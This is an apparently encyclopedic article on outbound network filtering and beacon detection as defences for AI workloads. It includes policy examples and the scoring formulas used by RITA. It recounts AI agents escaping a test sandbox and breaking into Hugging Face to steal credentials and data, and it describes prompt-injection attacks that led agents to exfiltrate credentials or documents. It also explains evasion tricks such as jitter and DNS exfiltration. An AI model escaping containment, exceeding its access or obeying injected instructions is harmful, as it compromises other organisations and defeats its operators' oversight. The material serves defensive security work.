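# Outbound network controls and beaconing detection as defences against compromised AI workloads

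## Why an intruder in an AI system needs outbound connections

Egress filtering and beaconing detection are computer-security defences that act after an intruder already has code running on a machine. Egress filtering controls which outbound connections may leave a machine or network. Beaconing detection searches records of outbound traffic for the repeated callbacks of a machine that someone else controls. Defenders used both long before the present generation of AI, and now apply them to AI workloads, the running programs that train, serve or evaluate a model, process its data, or run an AI agent.

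In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced its own part in it on July 21. OpenAI later found that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and taken credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. A lawsuit followed in California (Farrell, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, 2026).

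### What the intruder wants after the first server

One of those servers was a worker that opened and processed the datasets users uploaded to the site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weak points in that processing, and the worker ran the intruder's code as part of its normal operation. This was the initial access, the point at which an intruder first gets code or commands to run on a victim's system. It did not require a channel from the worker back to the intruder, because the malicious dataset arrived the same way as every other dataset.

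Running commands through a flaw like this is clumsy, so the intruder next wants better tools. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, an agent used the flaw to make the worker download and start a small control program. Every five seconds, the program fetched a file of commands, ran any new ones and uploaded the output. A channel through which an intruder sends commands to a compromised machine and receives the results is called command and control (C2). Both the download and the C2 channel need a connection to the internet.

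An intruder does not need to connect to the internet to look around, at least at first. The control program collected details of the worker's identity, processes and network settings, all of which were already on the machine. Some credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program act on other systems, are also on the machine, many of them in files or in the settings that programs load when they start. The machine has to request others, such as the temporary credentials that cloud providers issue in its name through a metadata service at an internal address. The control program also queried this service, which does not require internet access.

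An intruder with credentials can try other machines. Lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same organisation, needs only internal connections. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run as one pool) in under 13 hours. They then needed the internet again for exfiltration, which means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems. They copied private data to public storage and collected it from there.

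MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Much of the field uses its vocabulary. ATT&CK sorts the stages of an attack by the intruder's aim. The network needs in the table are based on how each stage usually works.

| Stage | The intruder's aim | What the compromised machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool download | Bring in further programs | Internet |
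| Command and control | Steer the machine and get results back | Internet, again and again |
| Discovery | Learn what is there | Nothing for the machine itself; internal connections for its neighbours |
| Credential access | Steal names, passwords and keys | Nothing for stored ones; internal connections for the metadata service |
| Lateral movement | Reach other machines | Internal connections |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest | Nothing, or internal connections |
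| Exfiltration | Get the data out | Internet |
| Impact | Alter, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Nothing, or internal connections |

A filter at the internet boundary therefore affects tool download, C2 and exfiltration, but hardly affects the rest. MITRE's *Filter Network Traffic* (2019) recommends restricting outbound traffic from public-facing servers. It says this may not stop the first exploit, but makes it harder for the intruder to confirm that the exploit worked and to control the server afterwards. For stolen metadata credentials and movement between machines, MITRE recommends limiting access to the metadata service and the traffic that neighbouring machines may send each other.

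The Hugging Face intrusion also contains an exception to the table. Before any agent had run a command there, one of them uploaded a dataset that made a worker return its own local files, including secrets, in the platform's normal response to an outside request. Because a response travels over the connection that the requester opened, a rule about which new connections a worker may start does not block it. The intruder can then use the stolen credentials from any machine that the victim's systems will accept them from.

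### Why compromised machines call out

The network usually prevents an intruder from connecting directly to a compromised machine to give it orders. Machines inside an organisation tend to have private addresses, which nobody can reach from the internet, and firewalls discard incoming connections that match no permitted service. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy Lite* (2008) described how attackers get around this by first getting malware onto the machine by some other means. The malware then opens a connection outward to a control system and waits for commands.

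*Command & Control*, a research review by Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014), identifies command and control (C2) as the step at which the compromised system "contacts back the attackers". The July 2026 agents also relied on outbound connections. The outside machine from which they ran their campaign had no direct network path to the cluster, according to a summary of Hugging Face's timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. The workers therefore fetched their commands from a public location that both sides could reach.

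Outbound connections work for an intruder because organisations concentrate on watching inbound traffic. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), says that security teams put inbound controls first and often leave outbound traffic open, partly for fear of breaking applications that depend on it. The opposite policy is default deny, which blocks every connection not explicitly permitted. The list of destinations a workload may contact under this policy is its allowlist.

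An intruder who cannot connect to a machine from outside also has to rely on it to connect out repeatedly for instructions. Each of these outbound connections is a beacon. The inter-arrival time is the time between one connection and the next from the same source to the same destination. For the control program at Hugging Face, it was about five seconds. Few programs that a person operates by hand connect at such regular intervals, so intruders often add jitter, a random variation in the interval. With jitter of 20 percent either way, a 60-second interval varies from 48 to 72 seconds.

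Encryption hides a beacon's content but not its timing, so defenders can still look for beacons in flow logs, which record who connected to whom, when and with how much data. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, describes the usual method, in which a tool reads these logs and scores how regular the connections between each pair of machines are.

Gardiner and colleagues give two reasons for acting at this stage of an attack. First, a defensive tool can catch the break-in itself only when the malicious file or message arrives, but an intruder can be detected at any point afterwards, and a single mistake may be enough. Second, stolen data commonly leaves through the C2 channel, so an organisation that cuts the channel early enough keeps its secrets even though it has lost control of some machines.

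The argument about damage applies fairly well to the 2026 case, since the agents used public datasets on the platform both to return command output and to stage private data. The argument about time applies less well, because Gardiner and colleagues were writing about intruders who stayed for months. They cite a median stay of 243 days in 2012, from the security company Mandiant. A defender has far fewer chances to notice an intruder in the thirteen hours of the 2026 case.

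### What sets AI workloads apart

An ordinary web server mostly answers requests, and it seldom needs to contact more than a handful of other systems, such as its database. Its administrators can list them, so a connection to anywhere else looks odd.

AI workloads are more valuable to an intruder than conventional ones. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, examined records from the company's cloud service for running clusters, focusing on inference pods, the units of a cluster that answer queries with a trained model. One such pod can give an intruder tokens for the cluster's internal services, credentials for the systems that build and store software and models, and an identity that the cloud provider's control interface accepts. On a conventional system, an intruder would expect to work through several machines to collect all of these.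 Containers on machines with graphics processors also often run with high privileges, so taking over a container frequently means taking over the whole machine.

AI workloads also routinely open files from strangers. Hugging Face called the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", and its own case shows why. A dataset can come with loading code or a template that the processing software evaluates, so reading the data can also mean running a program. Model files in some formats can also run code when loaded. Sharma and Sedai found that almost every production pipeline they analysed loaded model files without scanning them, but they do not say how many pipelines they analysed.

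AI workloads also install software while they run. This happens thousands of times a day across production clusters, as frameworks fetch dependencies and notebooks rebuild themselves, and security teams have learned to ignore it. In the intrusion that Sharma and Sedai's paper is named after, an inference pod installed a malicious package, and 86 seconds later identity credentials had left the cluster. The installation looked routine, as did the request to the metadata service, which AI workloads query for legitimate reasons. This single reconstructed case does not show how quickly such thefts usually happen, but an intruder's steps match what the workload does anyway, however long the theft takes.

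AWS notes that agents often need outside tools and other companies' APIs (the interfaces through which programs request services from each other) as part of normal operation, and advises customers to permit only the specific addresses an agent needs, not broad categories. Sohail points out that one task using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents call remote tools, can produce dozens of requests in quick succession. MITRE says intruders running a C2 channel commonly imitate normal traffic. A machine that fetches packages, downloads models and calls remote tools all day gives them much more to imitate than a quiet web server does, and its allowlist is longer.

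### Three threats

Outbound controls must handle three situations in AI systems, which differ in who causes the problem and what the outbound connection is for.

An autonomous intruder, an AI agent that carries out the steps of an intrusion without a person choosing each one, may break into an AI server from outside. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes one such attack, which the security company Sysdig observed. The agent got in through a flaw in a marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser, and took the contents of an internal database within an hour. Like a human intruder, an autonomous one has to control a machine it does not own and get data out of it, and egress filtering and beaconing detection were designed around those needs.

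An attacker can mislead a workload's own agent by planting text in the web pages, documents or tool output it reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. No foreign program has to run, and the agent already has credentials and permission to contact certain destinations. Sohail considers this the main danger and notes that the resulting traffic has the same structure as harmless agent traffic and differs in its content. There may be no beacon to find, because the instructions arrived in the material the agent was reading. An allowlist can still help if the planted text directs the agent to an address that is not on the list, and AWS recommends one on the basis of this case. Both AWS and Sohail present the threat as a scenario, and neither reports an actual theft of this kind.

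A model under test may leave its test environment. The operator already runs the agent and passes its commands to the test machine, so the agent doesn't need a command-and-control (C2) channel to get started. But it can't reach outside systems unless it gets through the outbound boundary, which is what contains it. In its first statement on the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models' only network access was for installing software packages through an internal server. That server could contact the internet, and the agents got out by exploiting flaws in it. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, according to findings by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that The Pulse of NH reported in *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

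The same agents were a containment failure for OpenAI and outside intruders for Hugging Face. OpenAI had to control outbound connections from its test machines, and Hugging Face had to control those from its workers. Hugging Face could not tell that a test had gone wrong elsewhere. When it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them.

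## The case for blocking outbound traffic by default

Default deny blocks any connection to a destination that is not on the allowlist, whether an intruder, a misled agent or a programmer's mistake started it, so it does not depend on recognising an attack. Most tools that act on outbound traffic look for signs of an attack, such as a destination on a list of known malicious addresses or an unusual volume of data. They work only if somebody has seen the sign before or can define in advance what counts as unusual.

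Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for planted instructions could not catch this, because the instruction came from the agent's own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would reliably prevent such a leak, specifically blocking the outbound request and restricting access to the credentials file. One prompt in one exercise is too little to show how often such tricks succeed, but blocking the request would have stopped all 24 transfers without anyone having to notice that something was wrong.

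Default deny also blocks an unapproved connection when the machine tries to open it, before anyone reads an alert. The theft that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed took 86 seconds, and few security teams could read an alert, judge it and cut a connection in that time.

People are also poor at approving connections one at a time. Claude Code originally required its user to approve every command that changed files or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can write only to its own workspace and has no network access by default. Approval requests fell by 84 percent. Anthropic said in its announcement that a compromised agent could no longer "phone home to an attacker's server".

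AWS is more cautious about blocking. Its guide advises customers to stop traffic only when the activity is confirmed or very likely to be harmful, because blocking disrupts services. Taken literally, this would rule out default deny, which also blocks many harmless connections. But the same guide recommends allowlists for both ordinary workloads and agents, so AWS apparently accepts the disruption where the owner can name the destinations in advance.

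### Impossible or merely tedious

In May 2026, Anthropic published a guide to securing AI agents, announced in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network, because an intruder may already be there. The guide includes a test for judging any control: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" (quoted in the newsletter post *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*). An intruder who persists can get past a control that only makes the attack tedious.

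Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), published the month before, gives the reasoning behind the test. Some defences work by making an attack tedious. Anthropic's examples include extra machines to pass through before reaching a target, limits on the rate of requests, services on unusual ports, and login codes sent by text message. A human intruder may tire of these and pick another victim, but an AI agent can keep working through them. Anthropic therefore prefers controls that hold against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to a particular piece of hardware, tokens that expire, and "network paths that do not exist".

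Default deny removes routes an intruder could use to send data out, whereas a rate limit only slows the transfer. If a defender limits a worker's uploads to one megabyte a minute, an intruder can still take a gigabyte in about 17 hours. If the worker has no route to the intruder's server, waiting does not help, and the intruder has to find another way out.

Defences that rely on a model's judgement also weaken when attackers can try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, they succeeded in 5 to 6 percent of cases. A firewall that blocks outbound traffic by default refuses connections to any destination not on its allowlist, however many times an attacker tries.

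*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* raises an objection to the test. Running AI agents costs money, so attackers do not have unlimited patience. This is true, and friction also gives defenders more time to notice an attack. But Anthropic's guide, as the security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes it, puts the marginal cost of turning a vulnerability into a working attack at an amount "measured in dollars". Even if a defence multiplies that cost by ten, it will not deter many attackers.

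A filter makes a connection impossible only while the software that enforces it works correctly. That software failed in OpenAI's package server in July 2026. At Anthropic, the widely used isolation software in its products held, but an allowlist proxy the company had written itself failed. Default deny leaves an intruder with a few components to break instead of an open internet connection. Breaking them is harder, but current AI agents are good at this kind of work, so the components need to be simple and well tested.

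The test does not favour egress filtering alone either. Anthropic's April recommendations put more weight on making every service check its callers' identity, and describe dividing a network into zones as a backstop.

### One request, four layers

When a worker sends a file to a web service over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, a defender might want to check the service's name, its IP address and port, the credential in the request, or the file itself. No single control checks all of these, so most designs combine several.

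The worker first uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn the service's name into an address. A filter on the resolver, the server that answers DNS lookups, can refuse every name that is not on the allowlist. The filter cannot stop a program from connecting directly to an address it already has, and it cannot inspect what the worker sends.

Lookups can also carry stolen data. An intruder can encode the data in the names the worker looks up and collect it at a name server they control. AWS warns that lookups through its own resolver do not pass through its network firewall, so even a strict firewall cannot stop this if the resolver is unfiltered. The firewall does have to block lookups sent to other resolvers, because those bypass the filter. Anyone with the right permissions in the cloud account can also detach the filter. AWS suggests organisation-wide policies that prevent people from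 creating a network without one.

**Address and port rules.** The worker then opens a connection to an address and a port, the number that identifies a service on the receiving machine. Cloud firewalls can check both. AWS documents that the default outbound rule in its basic firewall, the security group, allows all traffic, so the customer has to replace that rule to get default deny. Security groups also do not filter lookups to Amazon's resolver or requests to the metadata service. AWS advises customers to let only specific people and programs change security groups. The worker's own cloud identity should not have this permission, since an intruder on the worker can use that identity.

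Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running clusters, has its own version of these rules, called NetworkPolicy. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod may connect anywhere until a policy restricts its outbound traffic. An administrator can create a policy that blocks all outbound traffic from every pod in a namespace (a named part of the cluster), then add policies that permit specific connections. The first of these usually permits DNS, because the blocking policy also stops lookups.

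A NetworkPolicy can easily be weaker than it looks. It has no effect unless the cluster runs a network plugin that enforces it. Policies can only add permissions, so a policy that allows all traffic overrides a strict one, and anyone who can create policies in the namespace can in effect turn the filter off. Most plugins also don't apply policies to pods that share the network of the machine they run on. The security company Trend Micro notes that clusters do not restrict the creation of such pods by default, and recommends a separate rule against them. If a defender tightens a policy during an intrusion, some plugins leave existing connections open, possibly including the intruder's. NetworkPolicy also does not log blocked connections, so the defender needs another tool to detect them.

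A rule that allows traffic to an IP address may also allow traffic to unintended parties, because many online services change their addresses often and large hosting companies serve many customers from the same addresses. AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* recommends filtering by domain name where addresses change.

A **forward proxy** is a server that makes outbound requests for other machines and can refuse or record them. The worker sends the proxy the name of the service to connect to. The proxy checks the name against the allowlist, looks up the address itself, and passes the encrypted data along.

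A contributor to the blog of CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, built a small setup that blocks outbound traffic by default for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The web server NGINX acted as a forward proxy, and firewall rules dropped all other outbound traffic. NGINX also logged every request in a standard format that monitoring tools accept. In the published example, the agent could reach only two domains. The trial ran on a single-machine cluster and shows that ordinary open-source parts are enough to build such a boundary, but nobody tested it against an attack.

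A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can record the destination's name, the time and the amount of data, but it cannot read uploaded files or distinguish between customers' accounts at the same service. The proxy's operators can switch it off, and anyone who controls the rules that drop traffic not sent through the proxy can remove them, which would let workloads bypass it.

AWS's reference design puts a similar check in the path of the traffic, so programs do not need to be configured to use it. Workloads sit in separate private networks, all connected to a central router. The router sends all internet-bound traffic, including an AI agent's, through one firewall. The firewall can read the destination's name at the start of an encrypted connection, but the connecting program supplies that name, so it is weaker evidence of the real destination than a lookup made by a proxy.

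In this design, traffic to AWS's own services, such as storage, can bypass the internet firewall by going through private endpoints inside the AWS network. Each endpoint has its own policy, and AWS notes that the default policy grants full access. Under that default, an intruder could copy files to a storage bucket in their own AWS account.

TLS is the encryption that HTTPS uses. In TLS inspection, a trusted gateway decrypts outbound traffic so that it can check the whole request, including the credential and the content, and then encrypts the traffic again. The worker has to accept the gateway's certificate in place of the real service's.

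Anthropic needed this layer for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's API, so the API was on the allowlist. An outside party showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account by calling that API with the attacker's key. Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts requests to the API and passes only those with the session token issued to that user's machine.

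Inspection cannot reveal the content of data that the sender has already encrypted. Some programs accept only one specific certificate, so operators have to exempt their traffic from inspection. Every password and key that passes through the gateway is readable there, which makes the gateway itself a target. Its administrators can switch inspection off or add exemptions. An intruder on the worker gains nothing by deleting the gateway's certificate, because the connections then fail.

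### Why the controls must sit outside the workload

An intruder who runs code on a worker can change anything the worker can change. If the firewall rules are inside the worker and the intruder has administrator rights there, the intruder can delete them. Proxy settings are weaker still, because they are usually a line of configuration that specifies where programs should send their requests, and the intruder's program can ignore it.

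Written instructions restrain an AI agent less reliably than infrastructure does. Resilient Cyber's account of the Anthropic guide distinguishes hard boundaries, which infrastructure enforces outside the agent's reasoning, from soft ones, such as a system prompt that tells the agent to ask before it deletes files. Prompt injection or the agent's own reasoning can defeat a soft boundary. Resilient Cyber counts rate limits as hard boundaries, whereas Anthropic's April post lists them as friction. The two views are compatible, since an agent cannot switch off a rate limit but can wait it out. An agent should not be able to switch off an egress filter or wait it out.

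Claude Cowork mostly follows this principle. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine and would hold even if the agent gained full administrator rights inside it. However, Anthropic put the proxy that checks session tokens inside the virtual machine, because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An intruder with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with that proxy. An operator who runs workers in a data centre can avoid this weakness by putting the same check in a gateway between the workers and the internet.

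An attacker may be able to disable a control even if it runs outside the compromised worker. The agents at Hugging Face became cluster administrators, and a cluster administrator can delete any NetworkPolicy. A firewall in a separate cloud account with different administrators would still have been in place. AWS's central firewall can be set up this way because the teams that own the workloads do not need any rights over it.

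Isolation also makes monitoring harder for defenders. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their endpoint detection software, which tracks activity on employees' computers, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. So far, Anthropic provides event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

### The metadata address

The internal address of the cloud provider's metadata service needs its own rule, because an internet firewall does not affect requests to it and AWS security groups do not filter them either. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* warns that pods can query the service by default. The reply may contain credentials for the node (the machine that the pod shares with other pods), which an intruder can use to gain further rights in the cluster or cloud account.

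A newer version of AWS's instance metadata service requires the caller to obtain a session token first. This helps against flaws that let an outsider make a server fetch an address, because many of them allow only simple read requests, and obtaining a token requires a different kind. It does not help against an intruder who already runs code in the container, as *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (2025) points out, because that code can make any kind of request.

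The remedy is to block the address, which Kubernetes recommends doing with network policies. Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* adds that AWS customers can limit how many network hops the service's replies may travel, so that they reach the machine but not the containers on its internal network. This limit does not affect containers that share the machine's own network. AWS also suggests local firewall rules that block some or all of a machine's processes from reaching the service. The service can also have an address under IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, which stays open if a rule covers only the first address.

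A worker may legitimately need cloud credentials. The main cloud providers can issue an identity to a single pod instead of the whole node, with only the permissions that pod needs. The operator can then block the metadata address without breaking the worker. An intruder can still steal the pod's identity, but it gives less access than the node's would.

### A worked policy

Consider a worker that processes documents which customers upload. It needs a model API to summarise them, a storage bucket to read them from and write results to, and a package mirror, an internal server with copies of the software packages it installs. A default-deny policy for this worker could look like this:

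```
WORKER may connect to
  resolver           to look up the four internal services below
  proxy              to reach the model API
  storage endpoint   to reach the bucket
  package mirror     to read packages
  identity service   to renew its own storage credential
  anything else      refuse and record
                     (internet, metadata address, other workers)

PROXY
  forwards requests to run the model, and nothing else
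  refuses any request that already contains a key
  adds the company's own key

STORAGE ENDPOINT
  this worker may read "incoming" and write "results" in one bucket

BUCKET
  accepts the worker's credential only through the storage endpoint

PACKAGE MIRROR
  serves approved packages it already holds
  fetches nothing at a worker's request

CHANGES to these rules
  network team only, from a separate cloud account
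```

The worker needs three services, but the policy permits five connections because name lookups and credential renewal each need one too. The proxy looks up the model API's public name, so the resolver can refuse every outside name. The proxy also decrypts the requests it forwards and holds the model API key, so an intruder on the worker won't find the key there. Anthropic's Cowork likewise keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. The rule for the package mirror is there because of OpenAI's July incident. A mirror that fetches packages on demand has a live internet connection, and a worker can influence what the mirror does.

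Now suppose an intruder uploads a malicious document and follows much the same course as the agents did at Hugging Face.

| Intruder's step | Under this policy | If the operator leaves out the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Run code through the malicious document | Succeeds | No outbound rule applies |
| Download a control program from the internet | Fails: the resolver refuses the name and the firewall drops direct connections | Succeeds |
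| Connect out every five seconds for commands | Fails, with a record of each attempt | Succeeds |
| Read files and settings on the worker | Succeeds, and yields the worker's storage credential | Also yields the model API key, if the worker holds it |
| Take the node's credentials from the metadata address | Fails | Succeeds, however strict the internet firewall is |
| Connect to other workers | Fails | Succeeds |
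| Send data out inside DNS lookups | Fails: the resolver refuses outside names | Succeeds |
| Copy documents to the intruder's own bucket | Fails at the storage endpoint | Succeeds under the default endpoint policy |
| Upload documents to the intruder's account at the model API | Fails at the proxy | Succeeds if the proxy checks only names |
| Use the storage credential from an outside machine | Fails at the bucket | Succeeds, if the intruder can get the credential out |
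| Read waiting documents and falsify results | Succeeds | No network rule applies |
| Exploit a flaw in the proxy or the mirror | May succeed | Unnecessary if the internet is open |

The intruder can still read the documents in one folder and falsify results. Network rules cannot prevent either, because the worker needs the same access to do its job. The operator can reduce the loss by using permissions to limit the worker to one document at a time.

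The malicious document can also contain the intruder's tools, so the failed download hinders only an intruder who did not plan for it. Getting output back is harder, unless the service returns results to whoever uploaded the document. The intruder can then send commands in a series of documents and read the output in the summaries. No egress rule covers this channel, and the first theft of secrets at Hugging Face used a similar one. The operator would have to limit what a result may contain, or process each customer's documents on a separate, short-lived worker.

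Such a channel is slow and awkward. The agents at Hugging Face could send a command and get the output within seconds. That speed suits an AI agent, which typically chooses each step after reading the result of the last. If each command required uploading a document, the same intrusion would take far longer and leave a stored copy of every instruction.

The policy also makes the remaining traffic easier to monitor. This worker has five permitted destinations, all internal, so a single refused attempt to reach the internet is a good reason to investigate, and refused attempts every five seconds are a stronger reason. A refused connection from a web browser or a developer's laptop means little, because both contact new addresses all day.

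## The case for watching for periodic callbacks

A default-deny filter leaves open the connections a workload needs, and an intruder who breaks the proxy or passes commands through a permitted service gets past the filter. Many machines have no such filter. In each case, a defender can still search the traffic for callbacks from a compromised machine.

*MORTON* (Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues, 2020) describes a periodic callback found during a week of monitoring at two large companies. A browser extension on one device posed as an ad blocker and committed advertising fraud. Every 15 minutes, it looked up its servers' address in DNS and sent them an encrypted message. Earlier controls had not kept the extension off the device, and encryption hid the messages' contents, but the DNS lookups were visible.

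A blocklist of known malicious domain names is a weak substitute for watching callback timing. Daihes and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 20 percent of malicious domain names ever reach the blocklists that DNS filters use. The timing of callbacks also does not depend on how the intruder got in, whether through a flawed dataset loader or a malicious software package. Callbacks start early, too. In *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, Alageel and Maffeis (2025) examined traffic from honeypots, decoy machines that researchers leave open to attack, and found that the malware contacted its C2 server as soon as it had infected a machine.

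### Why callbacks keep a rhythm

Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day* traces how beacons developed. (The company makes two beacon-detection tools, the free RITA and the commercial AC-Hunter.) Early attack tools opened one connection and kept it open. Defenders learned to look for connections that lasted for days, so attackers wrote programs that connect, check for instructions, disconnect and wait. A program with a fixed wait of 30 seconds makes 8,640 evenly spaced connections in three days, so attackers then added jitter to make the spacing less regular.

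Sending callbacks over the internet hardly changes their timing. A later test in the same series, Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day*, recorded a 30-second beacon without jitter for a day. Of the 2,880 connections the company expected, 2,859 came 30 seconds after the previous one. Jitter varies the intervals, but the program still picks each one from a limited range, which becomes visible after enough connections.

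Callbacks also tend to be the same size. Most of the time the intruder has no new orders, so the compromised machine sends the same short request and gets the same short reply. Active Countermeasures' *Beacon Analysis* notes that the size stays consistent even when the attacker disguises the data, whereas web pages differ in length. In a traffic recording that Active Countermeasures uses for training, one machine made 108,858 connections to the same address, and 108,319 were the same size.

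### From a traffic log to a measure of regularity

A beacon detector first has to group related connections. Most tools group them by internal and external address. If the intruder's server keeps its name but changes its address, this splits one beacon across several groups, so AC-Hunter also groups by name. The design in the previous section would need AC-Hunter's third grouping, which is for traffic that passes through a proxy. A log from either side of the proxy shows the proxy as one end of every connection, so only the proxy's own log links a worker to an outside name.

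The detector then calculates the inter-arrival times, the gaps between consecutive connections. In the training recording, 22 of the first 24 intervals were between 1.05 and 1.09 seconds. The other two, 0.09 and 0.96 seconds, add up to about one normal interval, so an extra packet probably split it. Logs contain many such irregularities, and a useful measure has to work despite them.

Bowley skewness and the median absolute deviation both start with the intervals between connections, sorted from shortest to longest. The median, Q2, is the middle value. Q1 is the middle of the values below it, and Q3 is the middle of the values above it.

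```
Bowley skewness           = (Q1 + Q3 - 2*Q2) / (Q3 - Q1)
Median absolute deviation = median of |interval - Q2|
```

Bowley skewness runs from -1 to 1. It is zero when Q1 and Q3 are equally far from the median, and positive when Q3 is further from the median than Q1. In a perfect beacon, Q1 equals Q3 and the formula divides by zero, so a tool has to treat that case as symmetrical. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of an interval from the median, in seconds.

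The table works through two invented lists of eleven intervals. The beacon has a 60-second interval with jitter of 10 percent either way.

| | Beacon | Person browsing a website |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals in seconds, sorted | 54, 56, 57, 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, 31, 48, 95, 210, 640, 1,800 |
| Q1, Q2, Q3 | 57, 61, 64 | 4, 31, 210 |
| Bowley skewness | (57 + 64 - 122) / 7 = -0.14 | (4 + 210 - 62) / 206 = 0.74 |
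| Median absolute deviation | 3 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Deviation as a share of the median | 5% | 94% |

People click several times in quick succession and then stop to read or go to lunch, so the intervals between their connections are mostly short, with a few very long ones. A beacon's intervals are spread fairly evenly around their median.

If somebody switches the infected machine off overnight, the beacon's longest interval becomes eight hours instead of 66 seconds, and the average interval jumps from about one minute to about 45 minutes. Skewness and median absolute deviation do not change, because both depend on the middle of the list. The training recording has a real example, a pair of machines with 210 connections. The longest interval was more than eight hours, but RITA still measured a median absolute deviation of zero because a little over half of the intervals were exactly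 300 seconds.

Plenty of harmless software connects just as regularly. Active Countermeasures describes beaconing as "not good or evil", and names time synchronisation, in which a computer checks its clock against a server, as the most common false alarm. The last step is therefore for an analyst to add pairs they recognise as harmless to a safelist, so that the tool stops showing them.

Active Countermeasures' *AC-Hunter User Guide* (2023) describes how an analyst can safelist one address, a range of addresses, a pair of machines, or everything belonging to an organisation such as Amazon or Microsoft. Broad entries are risky because anyone can rent a server in a large company's cloud. The guide suggests trusting Microsoft's update servers without also trusting Azure, its cloud service. Even an entry for just two machines hides all traffic between them, including any that starts later. The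 guide recommends a written comment for each entry because, after a year, nobody may remember who added it or why.

### How RITA scores a pair

RITA combines several measures into one score. Hofbauer (2023), in *Malware Beaconing Detection with Jupyter Notebooks*, a bachelor's thesis, writes out the formula that older versions used:

```
time score  = (skewness score + deviation score + connection-count score) / 3
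data score  = (skewness score + deviation score + small-size score) / 3
final score = (time score + data score) / 2
```

Every component score is higher for traffic that looks more like a beacon. The time score uses the intervals between connections, and the data score uses the amount of data in each connection. The connection-count score rises with the number of connections per unit of time, and the small-size score rises as the average connection gets smaller.

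This formula undervalues slow beacons. In output from Active Countermeasures, one pair had only 24 connections, mostly 30 minutes apart. RITA measured no skewness or deviation in either timing or size, but the pair scored 0.833, or five-sixths, because five components were at their maximum and the connection count added almost nothing.

The AC-Hunter guide treats a score above 98 percent as highly suspect and one below 80 percent as probably not a beacon. Scores in between need a closer look. The guide's example is a connection that recurred every 2,048 or 2,049 seconds. Despite this near-perfect regularity, it scored 82.6 percent, so an analyst with time only for the highest scores would not get to it.

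RITA's fifth version changed the formula. Its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024), lists four components, each with a weight that the operator can set:

```
beacon score = w1 * timing + w2 * data size + w3 * duration + w4 * histogram
```

The duration score depends on how many hours the pair was active and how consistently. A beacon that calls twice an hour all day can score well on duration even though it makes few connections. The histogram score depends on the shape of the traffic's distribution, with separate settings for traffic that has two peaks.

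RITA's minimum number of connections is also configurable, and it limits how slow a beacon the tool can find. A program that calls every two hours makes 12 connections a day, so a minimum of 20 would exclude it from a one-day analysis.

RITA then adjusts the score for context. It raises the score if few other machines on the network contact the destination, if the destination is new to the network, or if it is on a list of known threats. It lowers the score for destinations that many machines use or that have been familiar for a long time. A pair reaches the top category, critical, only if these adjustments lift it above the high category.

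Active Countermeasures tried this version on a 30-second beacon with jitter. RITA rated the beacon critical, partly because its web requests identified it as a browser that nothing else on the network used. It also rated two other connections critical, out of about 100. The recording came from a single lab computer with ordinary Windows background traffic, so there was little other traffic to obscure the beacon. A busy company network would be a much harder test.

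Other tools measure regularity without using skewness. CMU SEI's *Algorithms Used Within Beacon Huntress* describes a Carnegie Mellon tool that looks for clusters of similar intervals. The operator chooses how close two intervals must be to count as neighbours and how many connections make a cluster. The tool can search for fast and slow beacons separately, so traffic that connects every second does not hide a slow beacon.

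### Searching for a repeating frequency

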